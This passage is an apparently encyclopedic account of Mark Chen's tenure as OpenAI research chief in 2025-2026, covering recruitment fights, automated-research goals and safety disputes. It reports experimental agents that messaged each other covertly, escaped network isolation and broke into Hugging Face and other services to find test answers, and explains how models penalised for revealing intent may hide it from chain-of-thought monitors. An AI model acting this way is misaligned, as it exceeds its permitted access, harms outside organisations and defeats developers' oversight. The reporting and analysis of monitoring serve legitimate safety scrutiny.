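While Chen was rebuilding the pre-training team, Meta was trying to hire his staff. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was assembling a new group to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. Wagner reported in July 2025 that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in two months. Zhao, who had also worked on the original ChatGPT, became the new group's chief scientist.

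Chen's first public reaction came in a memo to staff that Wired obtained in late June, in which he compared the departures to a burglary at home. He said he and Altman were working around the clock to keep people and were reviewing pay.

By December, Chen was giving a different account, telling the Core Memory podcast that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had declined. He said OpenAI did not match Meta's offers "dollar for dollar", and that people stayed for much less because they believed in its research. According to Chen, Zuckerberg had delivered homemade soup to people he wanted to hire. Chen has since taken soup to recruits from Meta.

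Chen's account is compatible with the reported departures, because his claim covers only his direct reports and he conceded that a company with Meta's money was bound to get someone. A dozen people would be between 2% and 3% of a research staff of 500. But that percentage understates the loss when those leaving include someone like Zhao, who knew how OpenAI had built its first reasoning model.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg also tried to recruit Chen, asking him in conversation what it would take and suggesting sums of up to a billion dollars. Chen reportedly replied that he was happy at OpenAI. The reported exchange did not include a formal offer.

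### Automating the researchers

Chen and Pachocki's main long-term goal is an automated researcher, an AI system that discovers new ideas by itself. They measure progress towards it, and towards artificial general intelligence, partly by "autonomous time", or how long a model can make useful progress on a hard problem without help. In September 2025 they told a16z that models had reached about one to five hours of reasoning. To work for longer, models would have to plan further ahead and remember more of what they had done.

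A physicist friend of Chen's thought the models were cute but not very useful, so Chen challenged him to give GPT-5 Pro an ambitious problem. The friend gave it the problem from his latest paper, and the model solved it after thinking for 30 minutes. Chen compared his reaction to watching Lee Sedol face AlphaGo.

That autumn OpenAI set itself a nearer goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and it reached that goal on time. Its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, in mid-August 2026 coding agents, which write and run code on their own, were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

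OpenAI's 2026 definition measures a task by how long a person would need to do it and allows for human direction, so it does not show that autonomous time had grown from five hours to several days. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI aims to have the full automated researcher by March 2028.

The agents have taken over very little of Chen's job. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of their output, and people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also expects compute may become a tighter constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks. Researchers who can write code and set up experiments faster will have more experiments to run, and Chen and Pachocki will have to turn more of them down.

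## Answering for safety, 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman made Chen chief research officer in March 2025, with responsibility for safety as well as capability. Chen soon had to answer for an old dispute over how seriously OpenAI took safety. He faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers.

### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

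Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the share of compute it had promised.

MIT Technology Review put this criticism to Chen and Pachocki in July 2025. Chen called the departures "highly personal decisions". He said researchers might expect the field to develop in a certain way and then find that the company was not reshaping itself to match. Both men said that alignment had become part of OpenAI's core business instead of one team's concern.

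Chen may be right about some of the people who left, but his answer doesn't address Leike's complaint, which was about compute and priorities. The claim about core business is harder to judge. People who train a model can deal with a safety problem earlier than a separate team that sees only the result. But a separate team with its own compute is better placed to object when the research is running late, and outsiders can at least check whether that team still exists.

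### Monitoring written reasoning

Also in July 2025, Chen and Pachocki co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.), a paper on a specific safety method. Its roughly 40 authors came from several rival labs, as well as universities and non-profits. Most are listed alphabetically, so Chen's place near the front does not show how much he contributed.

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. The paper argues that reading this text gives developers a valuable but imperfect chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, and that they could easily lose that chance if they do not protect it. Suppose a model has to repair a program that fails a test, and it writes that changing the test would be easier. A second model that reads the reasoning can alert the developers before the first model changes the test. If the developers then penalise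 the first model for writing such things, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and change the test anyway.

OpenAI had followed this principle since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki wrote that the company hid the model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look presentable through training, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying the model by training on its reasoning.

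### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several experimental models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them was mainly responsible for what followed. The company ran many copies of it as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and meant to keep most copies apart from one another and off the internet. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet.

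An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They closed the gaps they had found and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. Within a week, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test problems. Hugging Face reported the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

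OpenAI was monitoring the chain of thought on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the investigators had by then used hindsight to improve the monitoring. Still, chain-of-thought monitoring, which Chen had endorsed a year earlier, would probably have helped if OpenAI had applied it to the tests.

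Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press round table on 23 July. OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

### Safety teams under research

Chen's clearest documented decision about safety in this period was to reorganise the safety teams. In late July 2026 he told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of alignment, who would take a new post as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. WIRED, which saw the memo, quoted Chen's explanation that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing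 them more often.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* described the change as a repeat of earlier reorganisations. The change fits what Chen and Pachocki had said in 2025 about making alignment everyone's responsibility. It could also address one cause of the July failure, since the people who needed to know what one team had seen in May were not told. The drawback is that safety staff now answer to an executive who also has research to deliver, and Chen's explanation was that the research had sped up.

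A similar dispute followed in August over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team's work among existing groups. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether the team was disbanded, and less about who does its work.

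### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first pause over safety. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said it had also paused because it judged that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the July attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required it to stop development at that rating until it had better safeguards.

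The pause was limited. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, but smaller runs, other research and work on products continued.

OpenAI also introduced monitoring rules under which an automated system must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run.

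More incidents came to light in September. The Australian government said that OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. The 84 days run from the breach, so they may include time before OpenAI discovered it. On the last weekend of the month, the company announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

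### Chen's defence on 30 September

MIT Technology Review published an interview with Chen on 30 September, with his words "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot" in the headline. When the conversation turned to whether OpenAI was failing on safety, *Media Monitor* quoted Chen as saying "I do kind of reject the premise". He did not accept that a company's visible effects on the world showed that its models were unsafe or misaligned.

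That is fair as a general point, because a company that tests powerful models and publishes its failures can look worse than one that does neither. But in this case the evidence of misalignment did not come from OpenAI's visibility. OpenAI itself had described the models' actions in July as misaligned and written that the incident "should never have occurred".

Chen's main explanation, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary, was that the hacks were accidents during the testing of experimental models. He said that the known cases all belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. The dates partly support him. The agents' unauthorised communication began in May, and the Australian breach must have happened by early July, since 84 days passed before the news emerged in late September. But describing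 the whole sequence as one cluster hides a missed opportunity, because the break-in at Hugging Face came after OpenAI had dealt with one security incident and chosen to restart the tests.

On the day of the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again reached the public internet when they were not supposed to, for the first time since the company took preventive measures. Procedures that OpenAI had already dropped do not explain this incident well, which also weakens Chen's account. The company was still reviewing logs of agent activity back to January, so Chen could speak only about the cases it had found.

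Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all training runs, not just released models. The rule OpenAI published in August was narrower. It applied only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and required chain-of-thought monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which a model could use tools, such as software that runs its code. OpenAI may have extended the rule by late September, or Chen may have been simplifying. He also described clearer communication between the research and security teams, a direct response to the warning signs that did not reach the right people in May.

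The most damaging evidence against calling the Hugging Face attack an accident came from inside OpenAI. The New York Times reported that, months before the attack, employees had warned executives, including Brockman, that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. If so, the company knew about the weakness and did not fix it. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the report names no executive besides Brockman, so it does not show that Chen received the warnings, though training was part of the organisation he ran.

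An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continually improving its security, recognised the need to move faster, and had slowed development and held back models that did not meet its safety standard. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that staff had given the warnings. The warnings are plausible because, as Forlini reported, OpenAI had already acknowledged that it used to closely monitor only its "highest risk workloads".

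### What 5% to 10% of compute means

Chen said that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training to safety work. That figure and the 20% promised to the superalignment team are percentages of different totals, so the lower number does not necessarily mean a retreat.

The 2023 pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July of that year, so it did not grow as the company bought more. Chen's figure refers to the company's far larger resources in 2026. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and 1,000 in 2026, the superalignment team would have been entitled to 20 units in total, while Chen's shift would come to between 50 and 100.

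The superalignment team was supposed to solve a long-term research problem, how to control AI more intelligent than people, while Chen's figure includes the compute used each day to monitor current models, which rises as OpenAI trains more of them. OpenAI estimated in August that its new controls would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some parts of training. If those parts used a quarter of the company's compute, the addition would equal 5% of the total, the bottom of Chen's range, without any new alignment research.

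Chen was also describing a transfer, so his figure excludes whatever OpenAI already devoted to safety. It is good evidence that safety work gained resources after the attack, but it can't show whether OpenAI kept the spirit of its 2023 promise, which depends on how much of the compute goes to long-term research.

### Chen and Pachocki on slowing down

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all called for slower AI development by the time of the interview. Chen said that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier and that it aimed to set a norm for the industry. He expected that the world would have to prepare for open-source models that were as capable as the Hugging Face agents but deliberately misaligned. He argued that OpenAI's continued existence was important because it cared deeply about alignment.

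The argument is that if one careful company stops, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the people defending computer systems may lose access to the best tools. But any lab can make the same case for itself. If they all do, none of them will slow down much, even if they would all prefer to.

Pachocki had addressed this problem more directly on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. Deutscher's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) summarised the essay as a call for labs to pace themselves voluntarily. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

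His reasons concern two methods of alignment training. One rewards a model for good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model may not apply what it learned to situations the training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, broke into computers but still followed a rule against manipulating people. The other method trains a model on text that encourages good values. Later training on very hard goals can weaken the effect, and the model may learn to distort its apparently good reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

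Pachocki also warned that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. This weakens Chen's assurance about monitoring, since a company can monitor every run and still miss reasoning the model doesn't write down.

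Chen and Pachocki agree on a good deal. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, which is close to Chen's point about open-source models. He also wants OpenAI to stay at the frontier and keep working towards automated research. A coordinated slowdown would be compatible with Chen's refusal to fall far behind, because every leading lab would slow down together.

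Chen and Pachocki differ most on what should come first. Chen said that he did not believe humanity had to accept some probability of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that OpenAI was now focused on delivering benefits in areas such as drug discovery and materials. Pachocki also values those benefits but considers getting safely through the next few years "by far the most urgent" of the company's goals. Some of the contrast may come from the setting, since Chen was defending OpenAI to a reporter during a scandal, while Pachocki had time to write an essay.

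### The October dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. All three had co-written the 2025 paper about monitoring with Chen, and Korbak and Balesni were its first two authors.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In its public statement on 9 October, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

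The three researchers had published a letter the day before, denying that they had leaked concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site, or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify restricting outside auditors, and that colleagues would be afraid to raise concerns. They also urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, much as their paper with Chen had recommended.

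Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter described him as careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

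These versions are partly compatible. Someone can break a company's information rules while trying to help an auditor, and managers can enforce those rules more strictly against people who cause them trouble. Without the details of the alleged violations, outsiders cannot tell which happened here.

There is no good evidence that Chen took part in the decision. Korbak said that he was called into a meeting with the head of safety. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) attributed the dismissals and the defence of them to the company and did not mention Chen. Fortune illustrated its article with a photograph of Chen, but the photograph is not evidence that he made the company's statements.
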